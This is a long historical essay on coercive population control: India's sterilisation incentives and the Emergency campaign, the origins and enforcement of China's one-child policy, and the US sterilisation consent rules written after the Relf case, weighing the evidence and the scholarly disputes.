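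In 1966 the central government began paying states 11 rupees for each IUD, 30 for each vasectomy and 40 for each sterilisation of a woman. States could divide the money between the patient, the staff and a "motivator" who brought the patient in. The payments rewarded procedures whether or not they prevented any births. Epstein describes recruits who included women in their fifties and men in their seventies and eighties, each of whom counted towards a target as much as a young parent of four.

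The payments drew the most people where hunger was worst. In Bihar, during the famine, about 100,000 people accepted sterilisation or an IUD in 1966–67. The next year 200,000 did, most of them choosing sterilisation because it paid more. Numbers also rose sharply in drought-stricken Madhya Pradesh.

Some states then began to penalize large families. Kerala and Mysore stopped giving maternity leave to government employees with three or more children, and Maharashtra proposed denying such families medical treatment. Asoka Mehta, the planning minister, called population growth "the enemy at the gate" and said that in a war "some will get hurt". He later went to prison as an opponent of the Emergency.

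From 1971 the government held mass vasectomy camps, and male sterilisations rose from 1.3 million in 1970–71 to 3.1 million two years later. The political scientist Marika Vicziany, whose work Prakash follows, argues that the programme was already coercive, because destitute people took the money to survive and local magnates persuaded them. By the stricter test used in this history, the payment alone was exploitation and not yet compulsion, because a man who turned down 30 rupees during a famine did not face arrest. But the same magistrates, targets and camps were already in place when refusal later became dangerous.

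The last steps came during the Emergency, when states punished officials who missed their sterilization targets. The head of the civil service in Uttar Pradesh warned his staff by telegram that missing monthly targets would stop their pay and could lead to suspension. Teachers and clerks had to find people to be sterilized to keep their salaries, and the police helped when persuasion failed.

### What experts were willing to discuss

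In 1969 Bernard Berelson, president of the Population Council, published "Beyond Family Planning", a review of twenty-nine proposals for reducing births if voluntary contraception proved insufficient. Some were mild, such as better education and later marriage. Others would have put a fertility-reducing chemical in the water supply, issued tradeable licences to have children, or sterilised every man with three living children. Berelson rated the proposals on technical readiness, political and administrative feasibility, cost, ethics and likely effect. The compulsory ones scored poorly, and he concluded that governments should improve voluntary programmes before trying anything else.

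His article is therefore poor evidence that the Population Council wanted compulsion, but better evidence that a respectable expert could by then score compulsion as an option in a table beside tax reform. The same caution applies to *Memorandum to Bernard Berelson* (Jaffe, 1969), which opponents of family planning often circulate as a secret plan. Frederick Jaffe, an official at Planned Parenthood, was tabulating measures that other people had proposed, including "fertility control agents in water supply".

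Some experts went further than listing options. In 1967 India's new health minister, the demographer Sripati Chandrasekhar, proposed compulsory sterilisation for every man with more than three children. The cabinet rejected the proposal, so ordinary politics was still a safeguard. In *The Population Bomb* Ehrlich regretted that the United States had not backed the proposal with helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments, and called it "coercion in a good cause". In 1970 the Ford Foundation's Delhi office speculated about compulsory sterilisation. It conceded that such measures might seem "harsh or punitive" but thought the urgency might justify them.

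Ehrlich died in March 2026, and his responsibility for India's mass sterilisation campaign is still disputed. In *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, Dorling (2026) says that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged the campaign and that Ehrlich never expressed regret, but also credits *The Population Bomb* with widening access to contraception and abortion. That November, a leading scientific journal published a tribute with only one paragraph on the book. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) objected that the tribute left out his support for coercion. Ehrlich deserves that criticism, but India had adopted targets and payments, and its cabinet had debated compulsion, before the book appeared in May 1968. When he supported compulsory sterilisation, he was endorsing a proposal that an Indian minister had already made.

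### Eight million operations

The Emergency began with a political crisis unrelated to population. In June 1975 a court found Indira Gandhi guilty of breaking election law and barred her from office, and the opposition demanded that she resign. On 25 June the president proclaimed an emergency on the ground of "internal disturbance", and Gandhi governed by decree for twenty-one months.

It is less obvious why sterilisation then became so central. Drawing on the archives of the later official inquiry, the historian Rebecca Williams argues in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014) that the government meant it as a technical cure for poverty. Gandhi had promised to end poverty, and planners had long treated slower population growth as a condition of doing so. Aiyar (2025) puts more weight on Gandhi's younger son Sanjay, who held no government office and used family planning to build power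 within the Congress party. The two accounts are compatible, because Sanjay could not have moved so fast without the staff, targets and camps that the planners had put in place.

In April 1976 the government announced a new population policy. It raised the payments, tied part of the states' funding to their family planning results, and left states free to make sterilisation compulsory. Maharashtra's legislature passed such a law, but it never came into force. Officials elsewhere, without such a law, made sterilisation a condition of receiving land, irrigation water, electricity, rickshaw licences and medical care. The New York Sun's *Birth Control* recounts that Sanjay's associates in Delhi told people whose homes they had bulldozed that they would get new ones only if they agreed to be sterilised. In November police surrounded Uttawar, a mainly Muslim village in Haryana, and took away several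 hundred men, of whom doctors sterilised about 180.

The campaign fell hardest on poor men, especially Muslims and low-caste Hindus. In September 1976, India recorded 1.7 million sterilisations, about as many as in an average year of the previous decade. The state figures below come from the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), an answer to a question in parliament. The last column adds the parliamentary seats that Gandhi's Congress party won in March 1977.

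| State or territory | Target, 1976–77 | Sterilisations, 1976–77 | Ratio to target | Congress seats, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 | 4.8 | 0 of 7 |
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 | 4.3 | 0 of 10 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 3.7 | 1 of 40 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 400,000 | 837,000 | 2.1 | 0 of 85 |
| Karnataka | 244,500 | 488,861 | 2.0 | 26 of 28 |
| Andhra Pradesh | 400,000 | 741,713 | 1.9 | 41 of 42 |
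| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 | 0.9 | 11 of 20 |
| All India | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 1.9 | 154 of 542 |

India carried out almost twice as many sterilizations as the central government had asked for. State leaders competed to please the Gandhis, and some set targets far higher than the official ones. Officials who feared for their jobs treated the targets as minimums.

The government's inquiry, the Shah Commission, received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation and 548 complaints about operations on unmarried people. Both numbers are probably too low, since they include only reported cases. Nobody knows how many of the 8 million people were forced. The member of parliament who asked for the figures in 2025 also asked whether the records distinguished voluntary from coerced operations, but the ministry's answer gave no such breakdown.

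Foreign funders knew enough to object. A Swedish diplomat who toured a programme financed by Sweden and the World Bank admitted that stories of young, unmarried men being "more or less dragged" to sterilisation were too often true. The World Bank had pressed India to do more sterilisations, and its president, Robert McNamara, praised the government's determination after reviewing the programme. Epstein points out that coercion was never stated American policy, but finds that American officials did far too little to distance themselves from the worst programmes. The funders could not order India to stop the campaign, but they could have suspended their money and said why.

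### Which safeguards failed, and which one worked

The government silenced the press and the opposition within a day. On the night of 25 June officials cut the electricity to most of Delhi's newspaper presses, and police arrested opposition leaders before dawn. Censors then controlled what the newspapers printed. The Shah Commission counted about 110,000 people detained without trial or under emergency regulations. News of forced sterilisation spread by word of mouth, which warned villagers but put no pressure on ministers.

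The courts resisted for longer. A presidential order had suspended the right to ask a court to enforce the constitution's guarantee of life and personal liberty. Nine of the states' high courts ruled that prisoners could still file for habeas corpus on the ground that officials had exceeded even the emergency laws. On 28 April 1976, twelve days after the government announced its population policy, the Supreme Court overruled them by four votes to one in *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla*. During the hearing, Justice Hans Raj Khanna asked whether anyone would have a remedy if a policeman killed a man out of personal spite. The government's lawyer answered that nobody would while the Emergency lasted.

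Khanna dissented. He reasoned that the right to life and liberty did not come from the constitution, so suspending one of its articles could not remove it. He added that even without that article, a state under the rule of law could not imprison or kill anyone unless a law authorised it. The following January the government passed him over for chief justice, although he was next in seniority, and he resigned. His dissent failed as a safeguard because it freed no one at the time, but later judges could build on it, and in 2017 the Supreme Court formally overruled the majority's decision.

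An election stopped the campaign. In January 1977 Indira Gandhi unexpectedly called a vote for March, released most of her opponents and relaxed censorship. Congress lost power for the first time since independence, and she and Sanjay Gandhi both lost their seats. The Emergency ended on 21 March, and in the next financial year the number of sterilisations fell below 1 million.

Many accounts attribute the defeat to anger over sterilisation, and the table partly supports them. Congress won no seats in Delhi and Haryana, which had exceeded their targets by the most. But in the south, Congress won nearly every seat in Karnataka and Andhra Pradesh, which had exceeded their targets by about as much as Uttar Pradesh had. Police round-ups and slum clearances were more common in the north, so voters may have reacted more to how officials met their quotas than to the number of sterilisations. Northern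 voters also had other reasons to be angry, including the mass arrests.

The election was a safeguard only because Gandhi chose to hold it. Parliament had already postponed the vote twice, as the constitution allowed in an emergency, and could have done so again. Gandhi probably expected to win, and censorship may have helped mislead her.

In May 1977, the new government appointed J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice, to investigate. He delivered the last of his three reports in August 1978, according to Archives of Contemporary India. The inquiry established what had happened but led to very little punishment after Gandhi returned to power in 1980. When the same member of parliament asked in 2025 about compensation for the victims, the ministry's reply mentioned none.

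Parliament reformed the emergency power itself more thoroughly. The Forty-fourth Amendment, passed in 1978, replaced "internal disturbance" with the narrower "armed rebellion" as a ground for declaring an emergency. The cabinet must now advise an emergency in writing. Both houses must approve it within a month by a two-thirds vote and renew it every six months, and the lower house can end it by a simple majority. The amendment also made Khanna's view part of the constitution, so no emergency can suspend the right to go to court over life and liberty. Unlike the American law of 1976, it limited what could count as an emergency. No government has declared a national emergency since. The amendment did not change the sterilisation targets and payments, which came from ordinary policy. Sterilisation camps continued after 1977, and most of the patients were women.

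### Whose interests

The best-known history of the movement is Matthew Connelly's *Fatal Misconception*. The title refers to planners' belief that they could "know other people's interests better than they knew it themselves", a passage quoted in the Times Higher Education article *Fatal Misconception* (2008). Connelly also stresses that the foundations and international agencies answered to nobody in the countries where they worked. Indian villagers, for example, could vote against Indira Gandhi but had no vote over the Population Council.

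One of the movement's own experiments supports him. From the early 1950s, researchers from Harvard, with Rockefeller money, supplied contraceptives to villagers in Punjab and compared them with a group that received none. After five years, the women given contraceptives had the higher birth rate. Mahmood Mamdani, a political scientist who later interviewed the villagers, found that many had accepted the tablets out of politeness and never used them. They needed sons to work the land and support them in old age. The researchers had wrongly assumed that the villagers had more children than they wanted.

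The journalist Nicholas Kristof, reviewing Matthew Connelly's book, accepts that population planners made "grievous mistakes" and kept quiet for too long about forced sterilisation in India and in China, which introduced birth limits soon after the Emergency. But he calls the book unbalanced, because the planners learned from these mistakes and went on to save many lives. He says a history of medicine that dwelt only on bleeding and infection would be accurate but mislead people about doctors. Epstein agrees that most family planning was not coercive and that Connelly says too little about its benefits, such as the healthier children and fewer deaths in childbirth that result from longer gaps between pregnancies.

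They also disagree about whether the programmes worked. Connelly's most damaging charge, according to one reviewer, is that birth rates were already falling in many countries before governments intervened. He cites an estimate that family planning programmes explain less than 5 per cent of fertility levels in developing countries. Seligman (2008), in *A New Lens on a Familiar Question*, traces the figure to a 1994 study by the economist Lant Pritchett, who attributed 5 to 10 per cent of the differences between countries to such programmes, and most of the rest to how many children people wanted. As counterevidence, she cites a controlled experiment in Matlab, a conservative rural district of Bangladesh, where workers visited women at home and offered them a choice of contraceptives. Fertility there was about 15 per cent lower than in the comparison area, and women's health and household wealth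 also improved.

Pritchett and the Matlab researchers measured different things, so both can be right. Parents' wishes may explain most of the fertility gap between Bangladesh and France, while good services help many Bangladeshi women have the smaller families they want. Neither finding helps justify the Emergency. If Pritchett is right, sterilising people against their will addressed a minor cause of high fertility. The Matlab result counts even more against the planners of 1976, because it shows that a government could lower the birth rate substantially by offering women contraception and letting them refuse.

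## China's one-child policy and the scientists who projected disaster, 1978 to 2015

Indian voters ended mass forced sterilisation within a year of its peak, but Chinese citizens could not vote out the Communist Party, which limited most couples to one child from 1980 until 2015. The warning behind the policy came with a mathematical model built by a scientist known for his work on missile control. Scholars disagree about whether China's leaders adopted the policy because of the model or only used it to defend a decision they had already made.

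### A missile scientist and an imaginary island

As a student in Moscow, Song Jian specialised in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system such as a missile towards a target. According to UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), he was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser. During the Cultural Revolution, when Red Guards persecuted social scientists, military officials sent Song to a launch site in the Gobi Desert to protect him.

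In 1975 Song visited the Twente University of Technology in the Netherlands, where a young mathematician, Geert Jan Olsder, was asked to look after him. Olsder told Waning, in *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*, that when the conversation flagged over a beer, he described his group's work on population, and Song was immediately interested. The group had drawn inspiration from the Club of Rome, the association behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study which warned that growing population and industry would outrun the planet's resources. Olsder and his colleagues had imagined an island with no migration and asked how to correct the size and age structure of its population.

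Olsder and Strijbos, in *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, wrote the question as an equation. If p(t, r) is the number of people of age r at time t, and μ(r) is the death rate at that age, then

∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂r = −μ(r)p, with p(t, 0) = u(t)

In Olsder and Strijbos's model, everyone ages at the same speed, some people die at each age, and people enter the population only by birth, at a rate u(t) that the planner chooses. The planner must shrink the population to a target as fast as possible while keeping enough people of working age to support the rest. Olsder and Strijbos wrote that they were "not concerned with the social and political problems" of doing this. Their equations allow the birth rate to drop overnight and don't include how parents would be persuaded or forced to have fewer children.

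Olsder met Song again at a conference in Helsinki in 1978. *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* disputes the story that Song took his ideas from the Club of Rome. It points out that Song's name is missing from the Helsinki proceedings and that the book he cited, *A Blueprint for Survival*, had nothing to do with the club. Olsder's recollections are evidence that the two men met, though he gave them decades later. The equation did not come from *The Limits to Growth*, so Song could have borrowed the Dutch method and taken his alarm about population from another source.

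### What the projections assumed

Back in China, Song's team entered the population's age structure and death rates into a computer model, chose a fertility rate, and ran the model to 2080. The fertility rate is the number of children an average woman would have if current birth rates lasted throughout her life. At a rate of about 2.1, each generation replaces itself.

A century contains roughly four generations, so the model in effect compounds any difference from 2.1 four times. The middle columns below show that simple calculation, and the last column shows the team's projections.

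| Births per woman | Each generation compared with the last | Births after four generations, compared with the start | Song's population for 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.43 | 4.2 | 4.26 billion |
| 2.3 | 1.10 | 1.4 | 2.1 billion |
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.5 billion |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.3 | 0.8 billion |
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.37 billion |

China had nearly 1 billion people at the time. Even at two births per woman, the population would grow for decades because so many Chinese were young and had not yet had children.

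The projection that alarmed officials was 4.26 billion people. It assumed three births per woman, which was the 1975 level according to *China*, The Christian Science Monitor's report on the projections. But fertility had kept falling. The demographer Ma Yingtong puts it at 2.28 in 1980, and at about that rate the same model projected half as many people. Song's arithmetic was sound, like Ehrlich's calculation of doubling times, but the 4.26 billion figure relied on a birth rate that was already out of date.

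None of these curves implied a one-child rule until someone chose a target population. Song's group claimed that China's ideal population in about 2080 was 700 million or less, and that only a fertility rate close to one child per woman would bring the population down to that level in time. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) calls the claim pseudo-scientific. The target rested on judgements about how many people China could support, which control theory could not supply.

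Song's model also left out the preference for sons and the migration to cities that later pushed fertility down, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation reprinted by Kanebridge News. The lowest curve has held up better as a conditional forecast. Zhang (2025), in *China's Demographic Situation and Relevant Policy Recommendations*, calculates that if the birth and death rates of 2023 continued, China would have around 400 million people after 2083.

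### Why leaders listened to the engineers

China's demographers proposed a milder policy. In March 1979 Liu Zheng and two colleagues at People's University in Beijing recommended encouraging couples to have one child and firmly preventing third births, without restricting second births. Liang Zhongtang, a researcher from Shanxi province, argued at key meetings that many rural families would find a one-child limit unthinkable.

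Liang's study of the policy's origins, *「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景* (2009), describes how the engineers overtook them. When Song's colleague Li Guangyuan asked to join the first national conference on population theory, in November 1978, Liu thought an engineer didn't belong there and let him attend only as a listener. At the second conference, in Chengdu in December 1979, Li announced that his computer could print a hundred-year projection in under an hour. Liang watched him win over the whole room, including a visibly delighted Li Xiuzhen, who ran the government's birth-planning office.

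Speed was part of the appeal, but so was the political setting after Mao's death in 1976, when his successors wanted policy to look scientific. Social scientists had only begun to rebuild their discipline, whereas missile scientists had computers, powerful patrons and a record of success. The demographers could offer only a mixture of measures whose results depended on how peasants responded. Song could project the population in 2080 to the nearest ten million, although China had no reliable population data to support such precision.

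The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has made the fullest case that Song's work changed the policy. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argues that Song used the resources and self-confidence of defence science to redefine population growth as a national crisis, then persuaded the leaders that one child for all was "the only way out". This is almost exactly the process that securitisation theorists describe. She told Marketplace (2010) that Song "treated people like missiles", because he used identical formulas for both and changed only the inputs. She also credits him with breaking a political deadlock that had kept the party from adopting a strong population policy.

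### Had the party already decided?

Liang's answer to Greenhalgh is mostly a matter of dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 1978 | Premier Hua Guofeng promises to cut population growth below 1 per cent a year within three years |
| October 1978 | The party's Central Committee endorses "one is best, two at most" |
| January 1979 | A national meeting of birth-planning officials calls for economic penalties on second and later births |
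| December 1979 | Vice-premier Chen Muhua, who is in charge of birth planning, announces that "two at most" has gone |
| February 1980 | Newspapers publish the projections by Song's team |
| September 1980 | The Central Committee asks all party members, in an open letter, to have only one child |

Liang concludes that Chen's group proposed the one-child rule to meet Hua's target, and that Song publicised and defended a policy already in force. In February 1980, Qian Xuesen and a leading economist wrote to Chen about Song's work, and Liang reads her reply as a sign that she had not known of it before. He thinks Chinese scholars generally justify what leaders have already said. Boswell found that European civil servants use expertise in the same way.

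Liang has a stake in the argument, because his own proposals lost to Song's. He also admits that he could not find the original records of the June 1978 meeting where he thinks the idea began. And Song's influence could have started a little earlier than Liang allows. Kanebridge News reports that Song began giving officials his results in late 1979, about when Chen stopped accepting a second child. In 1980 the Secretariat, which ran the party's daily business, called meetings on population, and Tian, an economist who had worked with Song, drafted the report to the Secretariat.

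The minutes of those meetings would be the best evidence. If they show that leaders were willing to allow two children until they saw the scientists' projections, Greenhalgh is right about the decision that mattered most, but if leaders asked only how to present the one-child rule, Liang is right. Drafts of the open letter would also help by showing whether exceptions disappeared after the scientists arrived.

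When Song and others updated their projections with the 1982 census, they found that a one-child rule would give China 1.06 billion people in 2000, well below the official ceiling of 1.2 billion. Liang argues that the party could have let every peasant couple have two children and still met its goal. It did not, which suggests that officials cared more about the rule than about the projections. This evidence isn't decisive, because a leader who believed in the 700 million target would also have kept the limit.

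On the available evidence, Liang better explains where the rule came from. Greenhalgh better explains why the party chose the harshest form of the rule in 1980 and why the demographers' alternative got so little consideration. Olsder has wondered about his own part, but thinks China would have adopted a similar policy without him.

### Quotas, fines and careers

China began coercing couples to have fewer children a decade before the one-child rule, while Mao was still alive. In 1971 the government set targets for population growth and began a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which meant later marriage, longer gaps between births, and no more than two children in towns or three in the countryside. Local birth-planning workers recorded each woman's births, contraception and menstrual cycles. Some factories set birth quotas, and a woman without an allotment was not supposed to become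 pregnant. Officials harassed women into abortions and threatened to deny extra children household registration, which families needed for ration coupons and schooling.

After 1980 the party wrote in its documents of "advocating" one child, but officials enforced one child as a limit. Liang writes that they commonly took families' oxen, demolished houses and escorted groups of people to surgery. The party leadership criticised local officials for rough methods but never told them to stop imposing the limit.

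The campaign peaked in 1983, when doctors performed 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions and inserted 17.8 million IUDs. That was about 2 sterilisations for every 100 people, compared with about 1.3 in India in the worst year of its Emergency. That same year the United Nations gave its first Population Award jointly to Indira Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's programme.

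Rural resistance had already made some leaders reconsider. In September 1981 the Secretariat considered letting all rural couples have two children, or at least those whose first child was a girl. When it consulted the provincial party secretaries that December, most wanted strict control and none argued for relaxing it. Birth-planning officials also objected. The leadership dropped the two-child option and in 1982 allowed a second birth only to rural couples with "real difficulties". This was meant to cover couples with a daughter, but the birth-planning commission kept the wording vague because it feared that saying so would encourage the preference for sons. Many local officials used the vagueness to keep refusing these couples. In 1984 the Secretariat had to explain privately what it had meant, and by Liang's account the daughter exception did not apply nationwide until about 1992.

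From the late 1980s the party tied officials' careers to birth targets. Under the "one-veto rule", an official who missed the target could lose a promotion or his post even if the local economy was doing well. Whyte and colleagues link a new surge of operations in 1991 to this rule. India had also punished officials who missed sterilisation targets, but only for months, while the Chinese rule lasted more than two decades. In time many couples could have an extra child by paying a fine, but abuses continued. In 2012 officials forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion seven months into her pregnancy, and photographs of her in hospital spread online.

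### How many births did it prevent?

The Chinese government has long claimed that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births, and it presented this as a gift to the world at the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen. The first problem with the claim is that at least 70 per cent of the decline in fertility since 1970 came before the policy. Chinese women had close to six children each around 1970 and 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade. Fertility dropped in 1980, rebounded over the next two years and fluctuated for most of the 1980s. Couples were marrying younger, partly because a new marriage law made it harder for officials to insist on late marriage, as they had in the 1970s.

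Whyte and colleagues traced the figure of 400 million prevented births to a study that the birth-planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. Its researchers drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. The line fell from 37 births per 1,000 people in 1950 to about 33 in 1970. They counted the whole gap between the extended line and actual births as births the programme had prevented, which came to 338 million since 1970. Officials later raised the total to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the decline in birth rates during the 1970s.

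Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang (2013), in *Population, Policy, and Politics*, challenged the straight-line projection by comparing China with sixteen countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory limits. The projection put China's 1998 birth rate at 28.4 per 1,000 people. The average in the other countries had fallen to 22 by then, and China's actual rate was 15.6. So about half the difference that the commission attributed to its programme would have occurred if China had followed the average.

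The other half still amounts to roughly 8 million births a year in a country of China's size, and some demographers defend totals in the hundreds of millions for the programme since 1971. The critics reply that China's economy grew much faster than those of the sixteen countries, and that economic growth lowers fertility. They accept that compulsion did most to cut births in the 1970s, but argue that a gentler limit than the one-child rule would have continued the decline, and that South Korea and other East Asian neighbours reached very low fertility through growth and voluntary family planning. Sun and Li's *八十年代以来中国的人口增长*, a review of population growth in the 1980s, cites an earlier Chinese estimate of about 70 million fewer births between 1980 and 1988, far below the official claim.

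### Why correction took until 2015

In its open letter of 1980, the party told members that it could adopt a different policy in thirty years, once population growth had eased. Unlike the sunset clause in America's Civil Defense Act, this promise was not legally binding. Fertility fell below replacement in little more than a decade, but the limit remained for about twenty more years.

Critics had few ways to force a review. *More on the one-child policy's legacy* (2015) quotes Wang Feng as saying that the policy was made without "public deliberations, transparency, debate, and accountability". A critic of the policy wrote in the Taipei Times (2023) that Chinese decisions on population are still secret. Researchers with good standing could propose changes, but the government could ignore them. Zeng (2005), in *论二孩晚育政策软着陆的必要性与可行性*, called for a gradual move to a two-child policy ten years before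 the change came, warning of rapid ageing, missing girls and a shortage of money for pensions. In 2012 he pointed out, in *建议尽快实行“普遍允许二孩与提倡适当晚育”政策*, that government-approved experiments had successfully allowed two children for more than twenty years in areas with 8.4 million people.

Officials also had reasons to preserve the birth-planning system. It employed staff in every village and urban neighbourhood, and fines for extra children brought in money for local governments. The birth-planning commission had sponsored the study that credited the system with preventing hundreds of millions of births. In March 2013 the government merged the commission into the health ministry, and that November it announced the first significant relaxation of the policy, for couples in which one partner was an only child.

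Bad data made the case for change harder to prove. Village officials who would be punished for extra births had reason to hide them, and Liang describes the system of local statistics they built for the purpose. Government statisticians knew this, so when surveys and censuses found very few children, they could assume that villages had hidden the rest and adjust the figures upwards. A real collapse in births would look the same as concealment. The unreliable data misled even critics of the policy such as Zeng. In 2005 he wrote that Chinese couples were having 1.7 or 1.8 children, but after the 2010 census he concluded that most researchers had overestimated both the number of hidden children and the fertility rate.

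The pressure on the birth figures may have reversed once the government wanted more births. According to another Taipei Times article (2023), a 2016 sample survey, after the one-child limit ended, implied about 13 million births, but the official figure was 18.83 million.

Concealment was also the main way ordinary people resisted. Liang calculated that China would have had at most 1.1 billion people in 2000 if couples had obeyed the rules, but the census counted about 1.24 billion. Families who hid a child or paid a fine escaped the limit, often with help from the officials who were supposed to enforce it. Their refusal protected many of them, but because it was secret, the leadership got no clear sign that the policy had failed.

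In October 2015 the party announced that it would replace the one-child limit with a limit of two. It raised the limit to three in 2021, and the government now urges couples to have three children. Song defended the one-child policy in 2010 and expected the population to start shrinking only after 2035, but it began to shrink in 2022. Zeale reports 7.92 million births in 2025, the lowest number per person since at least 1949.

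## Consent rules written after the abuses, 1973 to 2026

Chinese couples could not get a court to strike down the birth limits. In the United States, a lawsuit over the sterilisation of two girls in Alabama led to federal consent rules that still apply. Most of the clauses address a specific way doctors or officials had obtained a signature from someone who did not want the operation or did not know what it was.

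### The Relf sisters

In June 1973 two nurses from a federally funded family planning centre visited a poor Black family, the Relfs, in Montgomery, Alabama. Time reported that they told the mother her daughters Minnie, 14, and Mary Alice, 12, had to go to hospital for more contraceptive injections. She marked an X on a surgical consent form, and the next day surgeons sterilised both girls. A third sister, Katie, had escaped an earlier attempt by locking herself in her room. The centre insisted it had explained the operation, but the mother denied this.

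The federal anti-poverty agency that funded the centre had started paying for sterilisations in 1971. It had printed guidelines barring the operation for anyone who could not legally consent, but the copies went to a warehouse after a dispute within the Nixon administration.

The family's lawyers and an organisation of welfare recipients sued the Department of Health, Education and Welfare. In *Relf v. Weinberger*, Judge Gesell (1974) reported that federal programmes were paying to sterilise 100,000 to 150,000 people on low incomes each year. Nearly all were adults. He did not estimate how many had been coerced, but nobody disputed the evidence that some had agreed because they were told they would otherwise lose welfare benefits. One doctor had refused to attend a woman in childbirth unless she accepted sterilisation afterwards.

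Congress had already banned such threats. Under the department's new rules, patients could withdraw consent without losing benefits, but nobody had to tell them this before they consented. Gesell ordered the department to require that warning, and barred federal family planning money for sterilising minors and people legally unable to consent. He even wrote of "the specter of overpopulation", and he left open whether Congress could pay for involuntary sterilisation. He based the decision on what Congress had authorised, so it protected patients only as long as Congress wanted family planning to be voluntary.

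### What each clause was meant to block

The department finished its permanent rules in November 1978. The left-hand column summarises the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

| Rule | What it was meant to block |
|---|---|
| The patient must be at least 21 | Operations on minors, such as the Relf sisters |
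| No funding for people whom a court has declared mentally incompetent | Consent given by a guardian or an official |
| No funding for people confined in prisons or mental hospitals | Pressure from staff who control an inmate's daily life or release |
| At least 30 days between signature and surgery, or 72 hours in some emergencies | Hurried decisions |
| No consent during labour or while seeking an abortion | Forms given to women in pain, or as a condition of other care |
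| An interpreter for anyone who does not understand the form's language | Signatures on forms the patient could not read |
| Spoken and written notice that refusing costs no benefits | Threats to welfare payments or medical care |

The clauses on labour and language also match complaints from Los Angeles. Dolores Madrigal said staff at the county hospital gave her consent forms while she was in labour, after she had already refused sterilisation. She and nine other Mexican American women sued in 1975. Their lawyer wanted forms in Spanish that an ordinary patient could read, according to WSHU (2024). The women lost, but Manian (2018), in *The Story of Madrigal v. Quilligan*, credits them with prompting California to strengthen its own consent rules.

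Temporary rules from 1974 had shown that a regulation could achieve little by itself. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 113 consent forms from three regions of the federal health service for Native Americans. *Investigation of Allegations Concerning Indian Health Service* (1976) reported that none of the forms fully complied. In 13 cases surgeons had operated before the end of the 72-hour wait then required. The health service had also recorded 36 breaches of a ban on sterilising people under 21. Outside doctors performed almost a third of the sterilisations in the four regions studied, and their contracts did not mention the rules. GAO did not interview any patients, so it could show that the paperwork was defective but not how many women had been coerced.

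The permanent rules had a better means of enforcement. A state's Medicaid agency must have the completed consent form before it can claim federal money for the operation, so a hospital that skips a step risks losing its fee. This gives hospitals a reason to check every case even if no patient complains, but only where the federal government is paying.

### Californian prisons

California's prisons fell outside that system. Federal rules barred the use of federal money to sterilise prisoners, so California paid for the operations with state money. *Implicit Bias in Counseling for Permanent Contraception* reports that more than 100 women in the state's prisons were coercively sterilised between 1997 and 2010.

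From 1994, California's own rules required senior medical officials to approve each sterilisation of a prisoner for birth control. Prison doctors sent women to outside hospitals without asking for approval, and the officials who paid the bills did not stop them. In 2014 the state auditor examined 144 operations performed over eight years and found defects in the consent process in 39 of them. In 27 of those 39, no doctor had signed the form certifying that the woman was competent and understood the operation.

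One prison doctor told a reporter that the operations cost little compared with what the state would save in welfare for unwanted children. Virginia's officials had used much the same argument in the 1920s. After the audit, California banned sterilisation for birth control in its prisons and jails and required them to publish figures on any operations done for medical reasons. The ban is easier to enforce than the old approval rule because nobody has to judge whether a prisoner felt free to refuse her doctor.

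### Women who want the operation

The payment rule also excludes willing patients. In 1977 a 20-year-old woman in Connecticut asked Medicaid to pay for her sterilisation. She had been pregnant ten times and could not use the pill, and nobody doubted that she understood her decision. In *Memorandum of Decision*, Judge Newman reluctantly upheld the refusal to pay. He found that the department had chosen 21 as the minimum age because it was the highest age of majority in any state, without evidence that people of 18 to 20 could not consent. He sent copies of his decision to the responsible officials, hoping they would find the money anyway.

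The 30-day wait now causes more trouble than the age limit. Many women want the operation right after giving birth, while they are already in hospital. *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests* reports that 30 to 50 per cent of them leave without it, more than 350,000 women a year. Some change their minds, and others have medical problems or cannot get an operating room, but several studies found that the most common reason was the lack of a valid Medicaid form. A woman whose doctor first raises the subject in the last weeks of pregnancy may not have time to complete the wait. *Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* cites a study in which 17 per cent of high-risk patients who could not get the operation became pregnant again within 27 months.

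Women with private insurance face no federal waiting period, so the delay falls on the poorer women whom the rules were meant to protect. *Final Federal Sterilization Consent Recommendations* (2023) proposes a wait of 72 hours and a minimum age of 18. Some advocates for disabled people defend the present rules because coerced sterilisation still happens. *Implicit Bias in Counseling for Permanent Contraception* describes the wait as a barrier but expresses hesitation about abolishing the policy, citing the Californian prisons and a Tennessee judge who in 2017 offered shorter sentences to inmates who accepted permanent or long-acting contraception.

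Those examples support a strict rule for people in custody, but they are weak evidence for making everyone else wait 30 days. A shorter wait, combined with the existing bans on threats and on seeking consent during labour, would probably keep most of the protection. In June 2026 the 30-day wait and the minimum age of 21 were still in force.

### Cairo changes the stated aim

The American rules governed the individual patient's decision, but much of the pressure in India and China had come from targets set by senior officials. In September 1994, 179 governments at the United Nations conference on population and development in Cairo agreed that individuals and couples should decide freely how many children to have. Governments could still want slower population growth, but they were not to give family planning staff quotas for recruiting clients. They were supposed to plan services around "unmet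 need", meaning people who wanted to avoid pregnancy but were not using contraception.

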